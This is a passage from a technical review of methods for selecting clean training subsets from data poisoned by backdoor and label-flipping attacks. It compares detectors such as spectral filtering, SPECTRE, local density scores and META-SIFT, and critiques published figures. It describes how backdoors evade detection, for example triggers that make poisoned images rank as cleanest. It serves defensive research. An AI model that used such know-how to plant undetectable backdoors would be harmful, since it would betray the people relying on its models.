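The "most certain" pictures are those the model classifies with the most confidence, so they are the closest equivalent here to a set with low outlier scores. They did worse than a random choice on three of the four datasets, although the CIFAR-10 result varied a lot between runs. Clustering did best on all four. In a separate test on MNIST with 80% noise, weights from a faster version of the clustering method also separated correct from wrong labels better than a random choice did, with an AUC of 0.958 against 0.922.

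Missing classes, rather than a lack of variety within classes, may explain some of this. A random set of 20 digits would miss one of the ten classes on average, and the most certain pictures could have missed several if Wu and colleagues chose them without quotas. Equal quotas would prevent missing classes. The trusted sets were also tiny, and a base set of 1,000 can include more variety.

Zeng and colleagues found no such penalty for backdoor removal. Against BadNets on GTSRB, Neural Cleanse reduced the ASR to 16.4% with 1,000 pictures selected by META-SIFT and to 18.8% with 1,000 clean pictures chosen at random. For I-BAU, the figures were 10.7% and 12.6%. Zeng and colleagues suggest that META-SIFT does better because it favours consistent pictures, which help these defences reconstruct the trigger more accurately. The differences are small, but they suggest that a base set of typical pictures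 is not always a handicap. Variety probably matters more when the defence uses the base set to judge every kind of training example, as re-weighting does.

Wu and colleagues' clustering method relies on people correcting the labels afterwards. Without that step, choosing one picture per cluster is dangerous when the data is poisoned, because pictures with the same trigger may form their own cluster, which would guarantee one of them a place in the base set.

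It would be safer to shortlist the lowest-scoring pictures in each class first, then choose a varied selection from them. The shortlist has to be pure, so it can't be longer than the largest pure quota. META-SIFT with five Sifters would allow a shortlist of about 500 dog pictures from which to choose 100. The older detectors would allow a shortlist of no more than a dozen.

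## Unsupervised detectors that can be repurposed, and how pure their selections were

A dozen clean images per class is too few for most defences, and that figure comes from a single backdoor attack. Zeng and colleagues tried the same five detectors against eleven other attacks and repeated many of the tests on other image datasets. Their results also help explain why detectors rank some poisoned images among the cleanest.

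### Detectors that work without clean data

A detector that needs clean examples can't select a defender's first base set, which rules out some of the best detectors. SCR caught more than 99.5% of the poison on average in each of the three datasets Yang and colleagues tested it on, but it rebuilds every suspect picture from clean ones. Confusion training needs clean pictures to mislabel. Beatrix compares a network's response to a suspect picture with its responses to clean pictures of the same class. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the two competing detectors that work without clean pictures are SPECTRE and FLARE.

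Some detectors need other information. Spectral filtering, for example, needs an upper limit on the number of poisoned pictures to set how many it deletes. Sifting doesn't need this limit, because the scores don't depend on it and the defender keeps the pictures with the lowest scores instead of deleting those with the highest.

### Five detectors against twelve attacks

Zeng and colleagues had each detector select 1,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, 100 per class. The detectors score a picture by one of the following:

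- its distance from the average picture of its class
- its distance from a class centre reconstructed from a trained model
- its position along the direction in which the features of its class vary most
- its loss early in training
- its influence on the model's loss on that same picture.

The label-consistent backdoor distorts correctly labelled pictures of dogs so that their natural features are harder to use, then adds a trigger. The smooth trigger is a pattern without sharp edges, the blended trigger is an image mixed into the whole picture, and the input-aware trigger is different for every picture. In the last three rows, the attacker relabels pictures into all ten classes instead of only "dog". The numbers are NCRs in per cent, where 100 is chance.

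| Attack | Poisoned share of affected classes | Pixel mean | Reconstructed centre | Spectral filtering | Early loss | Self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping, cat to dog | 16.7% | 48 | 40 | 104 | 186 | 168 |
| Random label flipping | 20% | 97 | 135 | 20 | 451 | 115 |
| Label-consistent backdoor | 10% | 20 | 83 | 167 | 80 | 0 |
| Narcissus | 10% | 100 | 1,000 | 60 | 180 | 117 |
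| Feature collision | 10% | 100 | 273 | 130 | 80 | 83 |
| BadNets | 33.3% | 111 | 114 | 72 | 99 | 89 |
| Smooth trigger | 33.3% | 9 | 135 | 68 | 135 | 29 |
| Input-aware trigger | 33.3% | 105 | 120 | 48 | 84 | 108 |
| Blended trigger | 33.3% | 18 | 123 | 65 | 161 | 36 |
| BadNets, all classes | 20% | 57 | 100 | 52 | 70 | 120 |
| Smooth trigger, all classes | 20% | 3 | 6 | 66 | 69 | 142 |
| Blended trigger, all classes | 20% | 32 | 11 | 58 | 733 | 138 |

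In 25 of the 60 results, the NCR is above 100%, so a random selection would have been cleaner. The only fully clean selection was the one self-influence made under the label-consistent backdoor. On the other datasets, 24 of 55 results were worse than random for GTSRB (traffic signs) and 19 of 45 for PubFig (celebrity photographs). META-SIFT selected no poisoned pictures in any of these tests.

A base set can be heavily poisoned even when its NCR is well below 100%. Spectral filtering did best against BadNets, with an NCR of 72%, but because a third of the dog class was poisoned, 24 of the 100 dog images it selected had the trigger.

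More computation did not make the selections purer. The pixel mean took ten seconds and never exceeded 111% on CIFAR-10, while self-influence took about seven hours, including model training, and was worse than random against seven attacks. However, the pixel mean did poorly on PubFig, where it reached 173%.

Zeng and colleagues also tried scoring randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copies of the pictures. Against BadNets, this raised the largest pure quota per class from 11 to 15 for spectral filtering and from 8 to 14 for self-influence. It lowered the quota for the other three detectors, including a drop from 6 to 2 for early loss.

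### Percentages that cannot be right

The 733% in the last row exceeds the 500% ceiling for this attack. Of the remaining 59 results, 24 are worse than random.

A second experiment on CIFAR-10 raised the poisoned share to 40%, where the ceiling is 250%. Four of its 60 results for these detectors are higher:

| Detector | Attack | Printed NCR |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed centre | Narcissus | 362% |
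| Reconstructed centre | Feature collision | 311% |
| Early loss | Random label flipping | 443% |
| Self-influence | Narcissus | 337% |

A small excess could come from chance variation in the random selection used for comparison. In one GTSRB test with 20% poison, Early loss has an NCR of 507%, which an entirely poisoned selection would get if the random selection were 19.7% poisoned. But the NCR of 443%, on data with 40% poison, would require a random selection with less than 23% poison.

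Zeng and colleagues conclude from the second experiment that more poison worsens several detectors, including spectral filtering. But in the same results, the NCR of spectral filtering against BadNets falls from 72% to 32%. This contradiction and the four impossible entries make the experiment a poor guide to the effect of more poison.

The 451% and 1,000% in the main table are within their ceilings. The 1,000% is also consistent with a separate precision table, which gives 0% for the same test.

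### Distance from a class centre

The simplest detector averages all the pictures in a class, pixel by pixel, and scores each picture by its distance from the average:

*s*(*x*) = ‖*x* − *μ*ᵧ‖,

where *μ*ᵧ is the average picture of class *y*. The clean end assumes that clean pictures look like the average of their class. The average of thousands of dog photographs is a blur, so the lowest scores probably go to pictures with little contrast.

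A small patch hardly affects this distance. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. Suppose they run from 0 to 1 and typically differ from the class average by 0.25. The squared distance is then 3,072 × 0.25² = 192. A white patch of three by three pixels changes 27 values, and if each is now 0.5 from the average, the squared distance rises to about 197. The distance itself increases by only 1.3%, far less than the natural variation among dog pictures.

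Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also found that the backdoor's signal was too weak to detect when they applied their detector directly to pixels, so they had to use a network's features instead.

Triggers that cover the whole image should be easier to detect this way, and on CIFAR-10 the pixel mean had an NCR of 9% against the smooth trigger and 18% against the blended trigger. This explanation is tentative, because its NCR against the blended trigger was 89% on PubFig and between 85% and 130% on three subsets of ImageNet.

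The second detector uses the same distance but a different centre, which is a representative input for each class. It reconstructs this input by training a model on the poisoned data and applying a privacy attack called model inversion. In its usual form, the attack starts from an arbitrary picture and adjusts it until the model assigns it to the chosen class with high confidence. Treating the pictures nearest this centre as clean assumes that clean pictures resemble what the model has learned to classify as a typical dog.

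Under the Narcissus attack, all 100 dogs selected by this detector were poisoned, although only a tenth of the class was. Zeng and colleagues don't explain the result, but simple algebra suggests a reason. If *t* is the trigger that the attacker adds to a picture *x*, and *c* is the class centre, then

‖*x* + *t* − *c*‖² = ‖*x* − *c*‖² + ‖*t*‖² − 2⟨*t*, *c* − *x*⟩.

Adding the trigger therefore moves the picture closer to the centre if ⟨*t*, *c* − *x*⟩ is more than half of ‖*t*‖². Roughly, this happens when the centre contains the trigger at more than half strength.

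If 10% of the pictures in a class have the trigger, the class average contains it at a tenth of its strength, so the trigger moves pictures slightly away from the average. The effect is tiny for a trigger as faint as Narcissus, which fits the pixel mean's NCR of exactly 100%. A reconstructed centre, however, may well contain the trigger at full strength or more, because the model has learned that the trigger is strong evidence for "dog" and the reconstruction searches for the most convincing dog. The poisoned dogs would then be closer to the centre than the clean ones.

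This is an inference, and it doesn't cover every case. The detector also selected only poison under Narcissus on GTSRB, but its NCR was 74% on PubFig and between 31% and 92% on the ImageNet subsets. Those images are much larger, and the reconstruction may have contained less of the trigger.

### Spectral filtering

Tran and colleagues look for poison in a network's features. Their method works on one class at a time:

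1. Train a network on the poisoned data and calculate the features *R*(*x*) of every picture in the class.
2. Subtract the average feature vector of the class, *R̄*.
3. Find the direction *v* in which the features vary most. This is the top eigenvector of their covariance matrix.
4. Score each picture by its squared position along that direction, *s*(*x*) = ((*R*(*x*) − *R̄*) · *v*)².

Poisoned trucks labelled "dog" should be far from the genuine dogs in feature space. This separation creates a lot of variation along the line between the two groups, which makes that line a natural candidate for *v*. The defender deletes 1.5 times as many pictures as the attacker could have poisoned, then retrains the network.

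Tran and colleagues prove a version of this. Let *η* be the poisoned share of the class, with *η* < 1/2, and suppose that neither the clean nor the poisoned points have a variance above *σ*² in any direction. If the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6*σ*²/*η*, some cut-off has less than a share *η* of the clean points above it and less than a share *η* of the poisoned points below it. This condition requires the averages to be at least 7.7*σ* apart with 10% poison and 24.5*σ* apart with 1%. The researchers didn't try to find the smallest constants that would work.

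That guarantee is useful for removal but weak for sifting. If 500 of 5,000 pictures are poisoned, nearly 50 could still be below the cut-off. The result doesn't rule out that those pictures have the lowest scores of all, in which case they would take up almost half of a base set of 100.

The clean end of this ranking is also in an awkward place. Since the score measures distance from the average of the whole class, poison included, the lowest scores belong to pictures between the centre of the clean group and the centre of the poison. Suppose that *v* points exactly from one group to the other, and that positions along it follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and centres *Δ* apart. The class average is *ηΔ* from the clean centre and (1 − *η*)*Δ* from the poisoned one. For a very small base set, the negative likelihood ratio is then

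*L* = exp(−*Δ*²(1 − 2*η*)/2).

If the groups are three standard deviations apart, this gives the following contamination.

| Poisoned share of the class | Contamination at the lowest scores | NCR |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 33.3% | 10% | 30% |
| 45% | 34% | 76% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% |

The distance between the groups is the same in every row, but the class average moves towards the poison as the poison's share grows. Pictures on the side of the clean group away from the poison would be much safer to select. At two standard deviations beyond the clean centre, the clean density is more than 30,000 times the poisoned density, but those pictures get high scores because the method squares their positions. It squares them because an eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so the calculation alone doesn't identify the clean side.

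Spectral filtering had an NCR above 100% against three attacks on CIFAR-10, which this model can't explain. The most likely reason is that *v* didn't point towards the poison. If the poisoned features blend in with the clean ones, the direction of greatest variation could reflect something harmless, such as how much of the picture the dog fills. Poisoned pictures would then have lower scores if they varied less than the clean ones in that respect.

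*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tests spectral filtering on a clean-label attack that keeps the trigger out of the training pictures. The detector was told which class was poisoned and flagged the 135 pictures with the top 15% of scores. A random choice would have caught about 15 of the 100 poisoned pictures, but in most pairs of classes spectral filtering caught none. The paper attributes this to the lack of separation between the poisoned pictures and the target class, but that alone would have produced a result near 15. Catching none suggests that the poison was concentrated among the lower scores, which would make selecting clean pictures by low score worse than selecting them at random.

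Spectral filtering does well when the clean images in a class are very similar. On GTSRB, it selected no poison after targeted label flipping, and had NCRs of 1% to 3% against the three all-class backdoors. Zeng and colleagues note that the features in each GTSRB class vary relatively little and are distinct from those of other classes. Low variation within a class corresponds to a small *σ*² in the proof. The method did much worse on PubFig, where the NCR was 160% for targeted label flipping and 187% for random flipping.

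The results also depend on settings that a defender can't easily check. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, applied the method to models that process computer code. They tried between 1 and 50 directions instead of only the top one, two networks for calculating features, and two removal budgets. The usual settings were not the best in two thirds of their attack scenarios. In one scenario, the backdoor still worked every time after removal with the usual settings, but only 4.29% of the time with better ones. No single configuration was best for every attack. Recall was also only weakly correlated with the attack's success after retraining, so even someone who knew which examples were poisoned could choose the wrong settings by maximising recall.

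### Early training loss

The early-loss detector relies on the tendency of networks to learn backdoors quickly. It trains a network for five passes through the data and gives each picture the score

*s*(*x*) = −*L*(*x*) = log *p*ᵧ(*x*),

where *L* is the loss and *p*ᵧ(*x*) is the probability that the network assigns to the picture's label. Pictures that the network has learned quickly have the highest scores. The clean end therefore contains the pictures with the highest loss, on the assumption that clean pictures take longer to learn.

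Here is how three pictures labelled "dog" might rank.

| Picture | Probability of "dog" | Loss | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat with a flipped label | 0.05 | 3.00 | Cleanest |
| An ordinary dog | 0.60 | 0.51 | Middle |
| A truck with the trigger | 0.95 | 0.05 | Most suspicious |

Under random label flipping on CIFAR-10, the detector had an NCR of 451%, meaning that about 90% of its base set had wrong labels. It also failed on GTSRB (507%), PubFig (439%) and the ImageNet subsets (234% to 366%).

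Reversing the ranking would help against label flipping but make the defense worse against fast-learned backdoors. A defender who doesn't know which kind of attack to expect has no basis for deciding whether to reverse it.

The detector was also unreliable against backdoors, which it was designed to detect. On GTSRB, its NCR was between 24% and 64% for the four backdoors with a single target class, but on CIFAR-10 it was 99% for BadNets, 135% for the smooth trigger and 161% for the blended one. The last figure had a standard deviation of 124 over three runs, so the result depended heavily on the random details of training. Poisoned pictures can have a low loss on average while a few have a very high one, and a small base set is drawn from the pictures with the highest loss, as in the earlier example of a good remover with widely spread scores.

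Backdoors with many target classes were harder to filter out, with NCRs of 272% to 325% on GTSRB. This is probably because the same trigger goes with a different label in each class, so the network can't use it as a simple shortcut and learns these images slowly.

### Self-influence

An influence function estimates how a model would change if one example were missing from its training data. Self-influence applies this to the model's loss on the example itself. In the standard definition, its size is

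*g*(*x*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*x*),

where *g*(*x*) is the gradient of the loss on *x*, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. The value is high for an example that the model fits only because it was in the training data. An odd picture that nothing else resembles is a typical case.

Zeng and colleagues use the negative of their function's output as the score. The standard function returns minus the expression above, so their score should be high for such odd pictures. Treating low-scoring pictures as clean assumes that the model would do equally well on a clean picture without having trained on it, because similar pictures support the same prediction.

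Poisoned pictures can also support one another. If 1,000 cats are labelled "dog", leaving one out makes little difference to how the model classifies the others. This may be why the NCR for targeted label flipping was 168% on CIFAR-10, 128% on GTSRB and 180% on PubFig. By the same argument, self-influence should fail against every backdoor with a common trigger, but its NCRs against the smooth and blended triggers on CIFAR-10 were 29% and 36%.

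Its NCRs against random label flipping, 107% to 115% on the three datasets, are harder to explain. Researchers have used influence functions to repair mislabelled data, and random errors shouldn't support one another. Perhaps the network had trained for so long that it fitted even the wrong labels almost perfectly, which would make nearly all the gradients tiny and the ranking close to random.

The fully clean selection under the label-consistent backdoor has a more natural explanation, because the attack distorts its pictures to make them hard to recognise. This may leave them with larger gradients than ordinary dog pictures. Zeng and colleagues couldn't repeat the test on GTSRB, PubFig or ImageNet because the attack failed on those datasets.

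### Clustering, whitening and isolation

Other detectors also meet the entry condition, but the evidence on them comes from removing suspected poison, so we partly have to infer how they behave on the samples they rank as cleanest.

Activation clustering splits the features of each class into two groups and treats the smaller group as poisoned. As with human inspectors, this verdict doesn't rank the accepted pictures, but a defender could score them by their distance from the centre of the larger group:

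*s*(*x*) = ‖*R*(*x*) − *m*‖,

where *m* is that centre. The lowest scores would be very pure if the poison formed a separate minority group. If the poison were in the majority, as in the CIFAR-100 example where it makes up 83% of a class, the defender would select a base set from the centre of the poison. If it didn't form a group at all, the method would divide the class along some natural difference and leave poison on both sides. Earlier work cited by Le and colleagues found that spectral filtering often does better than activation clustering on code.

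SPECTRE is an attempt to fix spectral filtering. It estimates the average *μ* and covariance *Σ* of the clean features using methods that a minority of poison can't distort very much, then rescales the features:

*z*(*x*) = *Σ*^(−1/2) (*R*(*x*) − *μ*).

This step, called whitening, gives clean pictures roughly equal variation in every direction. Any direction with extra variation is then suspicious, and pictures far out along it get high scores. Selecting the lowest-scoring pictures as clean relies on the assumption that clean pictures are near the centre after whitening.

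Yang and colleagues tested SPECTRE by telling it the target class and the number of poisoned pictures, which no real defender would know. The printed rates imply that it flagged exactly that number of pictures in each of the four tests below. We can therefore use its recall to work out what share of the pictures left in the target class were poisoned, assuming that relabelled pictures came from other classes.

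| Attack | Recall | Poisoned share of the target class before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10, 500 poisoned | 94.8% | 9.1% | 0.5% |
| WaNet, CIFAR-10, 2,500 poisoned | 53.6% | 33.3% | 23.2% |
| Blended, CIFAR-100, 500 poisoned | 20.2% | 50% | 79.8% |
| BadNets, CIFAR-100, 2,500 poisoned | 82.8% | 83.3% | 85.8% |

WaNet is a backdoor attack that slightly warps the picture. SPECTRE did very well in the first test, where poison was a small minority, but in the last two tests the pictures left after filtering contained a higher proportion of poison than the original class.

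The 82.8% recall in the last row is no better than random flagging would achieve. SPECTRE flagged 2,500 of the 3,000 pictures in the class, and flagging that many at random would have caught 83.3% of the poison. Yang and colleagues don't count this result as a failure because they set the threshold at 80%.

FLARE, which looks for groups in features from several layers of a network, worked very well against one backdoor but failed against another in the same tests. On CIFAR-10, it caught all the poison from a label-consistent backdoor without flagging any clean pictures. Against SSBA, a backdoor with a different invisible trigger in each picture, it caught 0.88% of the poison and flagged 49.66% of the clean data, so the unflagged pictures were about 9.4% poisoned, compared with 5% in the original dataset.

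An isolation forest needs neither clusters nor covariances. It repeatedly divides the data at a random value of a random feature until each point is alone, and repeats the whole process to build many trees. The score is

*s*(*x*) = 2^(−*h*(*x*)/*c*(*n*)),

where *h*(*x*) is the average number of divisions needed to isolate the point and *c*(*n*) is the number expected for a sample of *n* points. Outliers are usually easy to isolate, so they have high scores. The clean end assumes that clean pictures are in crowded regions, where isolating a point takes many divisions.

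A large, compact group of poisoned pictures is crowded too. The usual remedy is to build each tree from a small random sample, which thins out the group. That works when poison is rare, but a sample of 256 pictures from the dog class in the running example would still contain about 85 poisoned ones.

### Local density and the CLIP study

Local detectors compare a point only with its nearest neighbours. The simplest score is *k*-dist, the distance to the *k*-th nearest neighbour. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) divides this by the same distance for each of the point's neighbours and takes the average:

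SLOF(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σₒ *k*-dist(*x*)/*k*-dist(*o*),

where *o* runs over the *k* nearest neighbours of *x*. If a picture's *k*-dist is 4 and that of each neighbour is 2, its SLOF is 2. A score near 1 means that the picture is about as crowded as its neighbours.

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. Dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO) raises each ratio in SLOF to the power of the neighbour's LID, so a ratio of 2 becomes 8 if the LID is 3.

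*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) used these scores to clean training data for CLIP models. The researchers used the 2.3 million image-caption pairs still available from CC3M, a dataset collected from the web. Most of their attacks poisoned 0.1% of the pairs or fewer and aimed to make the model classify images with the trigger as bananas. After training a model on the poisoned data, they compared each image's features with those of a random batch of 2,048 pairs, using *k* = 16.

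At 0.1% poison, an average batch contains only two poisoned pairs, so almost all the neighbours of a poisoned picture are clean and far away. With a ResNet-50 network, *k*-dist, SLOF and DAO all had AUCs of at least 96.7% against every attack, and the isolation forest had AUCs of at least 94%. Early loss did worse, with AUCs between 28% and 64%. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to CLIP's training method, in which the loss on a pair depends on the other pairs in a random batch.

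They then removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and trained a new model on the rest. The ASR, which had been between 67% and 100%, fell below 1% for seven of nine attacks. It was 9.6% for a trigger that imitates a photo filter and 15% for an attack with three triggers and several targets. Accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed.

This is strong evidence for removal, but the study didn't measure the purity of the lowest scores, and an AUC close to 100% gives little information about such a small part of the ranking. The setting is also too easy to be a good test of sifting, because at 0.01% poison, 1,000 random pairs would contain no poison about 90% of the time.

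Sifting would be harder if the base set had to include pairs about bananas. One of the attacks poisoned only pairs whose captions already mentioned bananas, its target. The poisoned pairs made up 0.07% of the data, so at least 1,600 captions mentioned bananas. If not many more did, an attack that added 2,300 false banana captions would have poisoned more than half of the pairs about bananas.

Huang and colleagues also varied the poisoned share of the dataset for one patch trigger. The columns below show the AUC at each share, in per cent and rounded to one decimal place. All columns use *k* = 16 except the last.

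| Score | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 10%, *k* = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k*-dist | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.4 | 100.0 |
| SLOF | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 63.0 | 100.0 |
| DAO | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 64.9 | 100.0 |
| LID | 99.3 | 69.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |

LID ranks the data backwards. With 5% poison, almost every poisoned pair scores lower than almost every clean one. A base set drawn from the low-scoring end, which is supposed to be clean, would therefore be mostly poison, and the defender could not tell this from the scores alone.

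The other three are more robust, and increasing *k* to 256 restored their performance at 10% poisoning. At that rate, an average batch contained about 205 poisoned pairs, so a neighbourhood of 256 had to include clean ones. But *k*-dist was perfect at 5% poisoning with *k* = 16, even though each batch contained about 100 poisoned pairs. The poison in this test must have been more spread out than the clean data.

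An attacker's pictures won't always be so spread out. In the masking example, where the poison formed a denser group than the genuine dogs, *k*-dist would give the poisoned pictures the lowest scores. SLOF would score pictures inside either group near 1 and do little better than chance. In a random batch of 2,048 dogs from the running example, *k* would have to be about 700 for neighbourhoods to extend beyond the poisoned group, and neighbourhoods that large would hardly be local.

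The table below lists the assumption behind trusting the samples each detector ranks as cleanest, and the kind of attack that breaks that assumption. "Expected" marks failures inferred from how the detector works, without a direct test of sifting. Isolation forests and local density scores can work on raw data, but for images they normally use features from a trained model.

| Detector | Needs a trained model? | Assumption at the clean end | What breaks it |
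|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel mean | No | Clean pictures look like the class average | Small patches and faint clean-label triggers |
| Reconstructed centre | Yes | Clean pictures look like the model's typical example | Clean-label backdoors such as Narcissus |
| Spectral filtering | Yes | Clean pictures are near the class average along the main direction of variation | Clean-label attacks whose features blend into the class |
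| Early loss | Yes, briefly | Clean pictures are slow to learn | Label flipping |
| Self-influence | Yes | The model doesn't depend on having seen a clean picture | Label flipping |
| Activation clustering | Yes | Clean pictures form the larger of two groups | Expected: attacks that poison most of a class or form no separate group |
| SPECTRE | Yes | Clean pictures are near the centre after whitening | Expected: attacks that poison half of a class or more |
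| Isolation forest | Yes, for pictures | Clean pictures are hard to isolate | Expected: a trigger that produces a large, compact group |
| *k*-dist, SLOF and DAO | Yes, for pictures | Clean pictures are close to their neighbours | Expected: a compact group with more than *k* poisoned pictures |
| LID | Yes, for pictures | Few extra neighbours appear as the radius around a clean picture grows | Expected: a patch backdoor with 1% poison or more |

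## Methods that select for purity directly

The detectors in the previous section score the pictures first, and the base set comes out of the ranking. A defender can also search for a group of examples that are consistent with one another, then judge the rest against it. Statisticians have done this since the 1980s, and some recent defences against poisoning use a similar idea.

### The most consistent half

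Peter Rousseeuw's minimum covariance determinant gets around the circular problem of learning what is normal from contaminated data. It looks for the *h* out of *n* points whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, where *h* is at least about half of *n*. The determinant reflects how much space the points take up, so this is the most compact group of that size. The method calculates the group's centre and spread, then measures how far every point is from that centre.

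With only one measurement per point, the determinant is the variance. Suppose there are six clean measurements, 10, 13, 14, 15, 17 and 20, and an attacker adds 50, 50 and 51. The five points with the smallest variance are 10, 13, 14, 15 and 17, with a mean of 13.8 and a standard deviation of 2.3. The clean value of 20 is less than three standard deviations from this mean, while the poisoned values are more than 15 away.

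The size of the group matters. The most compact group of three is 50, 50 and 51, which is all poison. A group of five can't consist only of poison, and any mixture of poison and clean points has a range of at least 30. A defender who needs just a few clean points is therefore safer finding a consistent majority and taking a few points from the middle of it than looking for the few points that are most alike. This also works against a dense cluster of poison like the one in the masking example, provided the cluster is a minority and far enough from the clean data.

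There are usually too many possible groups of *h* points to check them all, so the standard algorithm starts with a rough guess at the group. It calculates the group's centre and spread, replaces the group with the *h* points closest to that centre, and repeats until the group stops changing.

Shen and Sanghavi applied the same kind of alternation to machine learning in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (2019). They train a model, keep a fixed fraction of the examples, choosing those with the lowest loss, retrain on those, and repeat. They proved that this recovers the right parameters for some simple models, and reported good results for image classifiers trained on data with wrong labels or backdoors. But the method assumes that bad examples have a high loss, the opposite of what the early-loss detector assumes. If the model learns a backdoor in the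 first round, the poisoned images have a low loss and the method keeps them.

### Splitting the data against itself

Zeng and colleagues try to avoid this problem by measuring loss on examples the model has not trained on. Their method, META-SIFT, starts from the idea of splitting the dataset into a training part and a test part so that a model trained on the training part has the highest possible total loss on the test part.

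In the running example, suppose that all 2,500 poisoned pictures are in the test part. The model has never seen the trigger, so it might give each relabelled truck a 1% probability of being a dog. That is a loss of 4.6 per picture, or about 11,500 in total. If half of the poison is in the training part instead, the model learns the trigger and might give the other 1,250 pictures a 95% probability of being dogs. The loss is then 0.05 per picture, or about 64 in total. The highest loss therefore comes from keeping all the poison out of the training part.

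Zeng and colleagues provide some evidence for this premise. They trained a model on the clean part of CIFAR-10 until its average loss there was 0.001. The model's average loss on the poisoned pictures was then 5.135.

Because META-SIFT assumes that poison is a minority, the training part must contain at least half of the data. It must also contain the same number of pictures from each class. The total loss rises with every picture in the test part, so the best division tends to make the training part as small as the rule allows. The test part would then contain the poison and the clean pictures that are hardest to predict from the others. This suggests that META-SIFT favours consistent pictures by design, much as Rousseeuw's method does.

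### From a division to a ranking

Nobody could train a model on every possible division, so Zeng and colleagues replace the two parts with weights. Each picture *x*ᵢ gets a weight *v*ᵢ between 0 and 1, where 1 puts it fully in the training part and 0 puts it fully in the test part. The problem is then to choose weights that maximise

Σᵢ (1 − *v*ᵢ) *L*(*θ̂*, *x*ᵢ), where *θ̂* minimises Σᵢ *v*ᵢ *L*(*θ*, *x*ᵢ).

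Here *L* is the loss, *θ* stands for the classifier's parameters, and *θ̂* for the parameters it has after weighted training.

CIFAR-10 would still require finding 50,000 weights. Instead, a small network with about 100 nodes computes each picture's weight from that picture's loss alone. Two pictures with the same loss therefore get the same weight, whatever their labels.

The procedure is as follows:

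1. Train a classifier on the whole dataset for one pass, with every weight set to 1.
2. Go through the data once more in small batches. For each batch, make a trial update to the classifier, calculate how a change in the weighting network would affect the objective, update the weighting network, and then update the classifier with the new weights.
3. Repeat both passes with different random seeds to produce several pairs of classifier and weighting network. Each pair is a Sifter, and the main tests use five.
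4. Give each Sifter its own copy of the dataset, with every picture randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred.
5. Average the weights that each picture receives, and select the pictures with the highest averages in each class.

Most of the data stays in the training part because the weights start close to 1 and most of them don't fall very far in a single pass. No explicit rule requires this.

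In step 2, Zeng and colleagues define the problem as a maximisation but write the update to the weighting network as gradient descent, which would reduce the quantity they want to maximise. Suppose two pictures each have a weight of 0.9, with losses of 0.1 and 3, so the objective is 0.31. Lowering the weight of the high-loss picture to 0.8 raises the objective to 0.61, while lowering the weight of the low-loss picture to 0.8 raises it only to 0.32. Maximising therefore mainly lowers the weights of high-loss pictures, whereas descent would raise them, leaving aside the weights' indirect effect on the classifier.

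Maximisation fits the paper's reported results, in which pictures with wrong labels get small weights. The formula for the update may contain a sign error, or the code may minimise the negative of the objective. The artifact appendix by Zeng and colleagues explains how to install, run and tune the released code, but it doesn't give the formula. Anyone reimplementing META-SIFT from the paper should check the sign in the code.

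### What the altered copies contribute

If the weight falls steadily as the loss rises, META-SIFT selects the pictures with the lowest loss. This reverses the early-loss detector, which treats low loss as a sign of poisoning. META-SIFT should therefore work well against label flipping, where the early-loss detector failed badly, but it should fail against a backdoor that the classifier begins to learn in the first pass.

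The random alterations probably explain why it doesn't. A classifier that has learned to associate a patch in one corner with dogs may not recognise the patch after cropping, rotation or blurring. Without a working trigger, the picture is a truck labelled "dog", so its loss is high. A genuine dog is usually still recognisable after the same alterations.

This is an inference, but a test by Zeng and colleagues supports it. They measured the largest pure quota per class with different alterations, using BadNets with 5% poison on CIFAR-10.

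| Alteration | Largest pure quota per class |
|---|---|
| None | 28 |
| Vertical flip only | 15 |
| Horizontal flip only | 178 |
| Crop and blur | 499 |

Without the alterations, META-SIFT is only about twice as good as the best of the five older detectors. The vertical flip may do harm because upside-down animals are hard to recognise even in clean pictures. The alterations made the early-loss detector worse, possibly because they raise the loss of poisoned pictures and that detector selects pictures with a high loss.

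Averaging over several Sifters helps too. Going from one Sifter to five raised the largest pure base set from 1,550 to 5,170 pictures.

### How pure the selections were

With a budget of 1,000 pictures, META-SIFT had an NCR of 0% against all twelve attacks on CIFAR-10. Its NCR was also 0% at lower poison ratios and with 40% of the affected classes poisoned. Zeng and colleagues report a pure selection in 95 settings across CIFAR-10, the traffic signs, the celebrity photographs and three subsets of ImageNet.

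They ran each test three times. Three pure selections are weak evidence about a single setting, since a method that failed half the time would still produce them one time in eight. But 285 pure selections would be very unlikely if META-SIFT often failed against these kinds of attacks. The PubFig results are weaker evidence than the others because each class supplies only 12 pictures on average. If 10% of a class is poisoned, a random selection of 12 is pure 28% of the time.

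The results changed abruptly when the poison reached 50% of the affected classes. The NCR was between 24% and 63%, depending on the attack, so between 12% and 32% of the selected pictures were poisoned. Zeng and colleagues expected a failure here, because the poison is no longer a minority. Yet all twelve average NCRs were well below 100%. They would have been near 100% if clean pictures were distinguished only by being in the majority, because META-SIFT would then have chosen poison about as often as clean data. The alterations may still help META-SIFT select clean pictures when they are not in the majority.

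META-SIFT also needs a lot of memory, because it holds several models and several altered copies of the dataset. Zeng and colleagues exaggerate when they call it orders of magnitude faster than existing methods. On CIFAR-10, it took 500 seconds, about a fiftieth of the time for self-influence and a tenth of the time for detectors that need a fully trained model, but early loss took only 210 seconds, and the pixel mean was faster still. For ImageNet, they recommend splitting the 1,000 classes into smaller groups and sifting each group separately. They needed 600 seconds for ten classes, so at that rate all of ImageNet would take about 17 hours.

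### Using the selections in real defences

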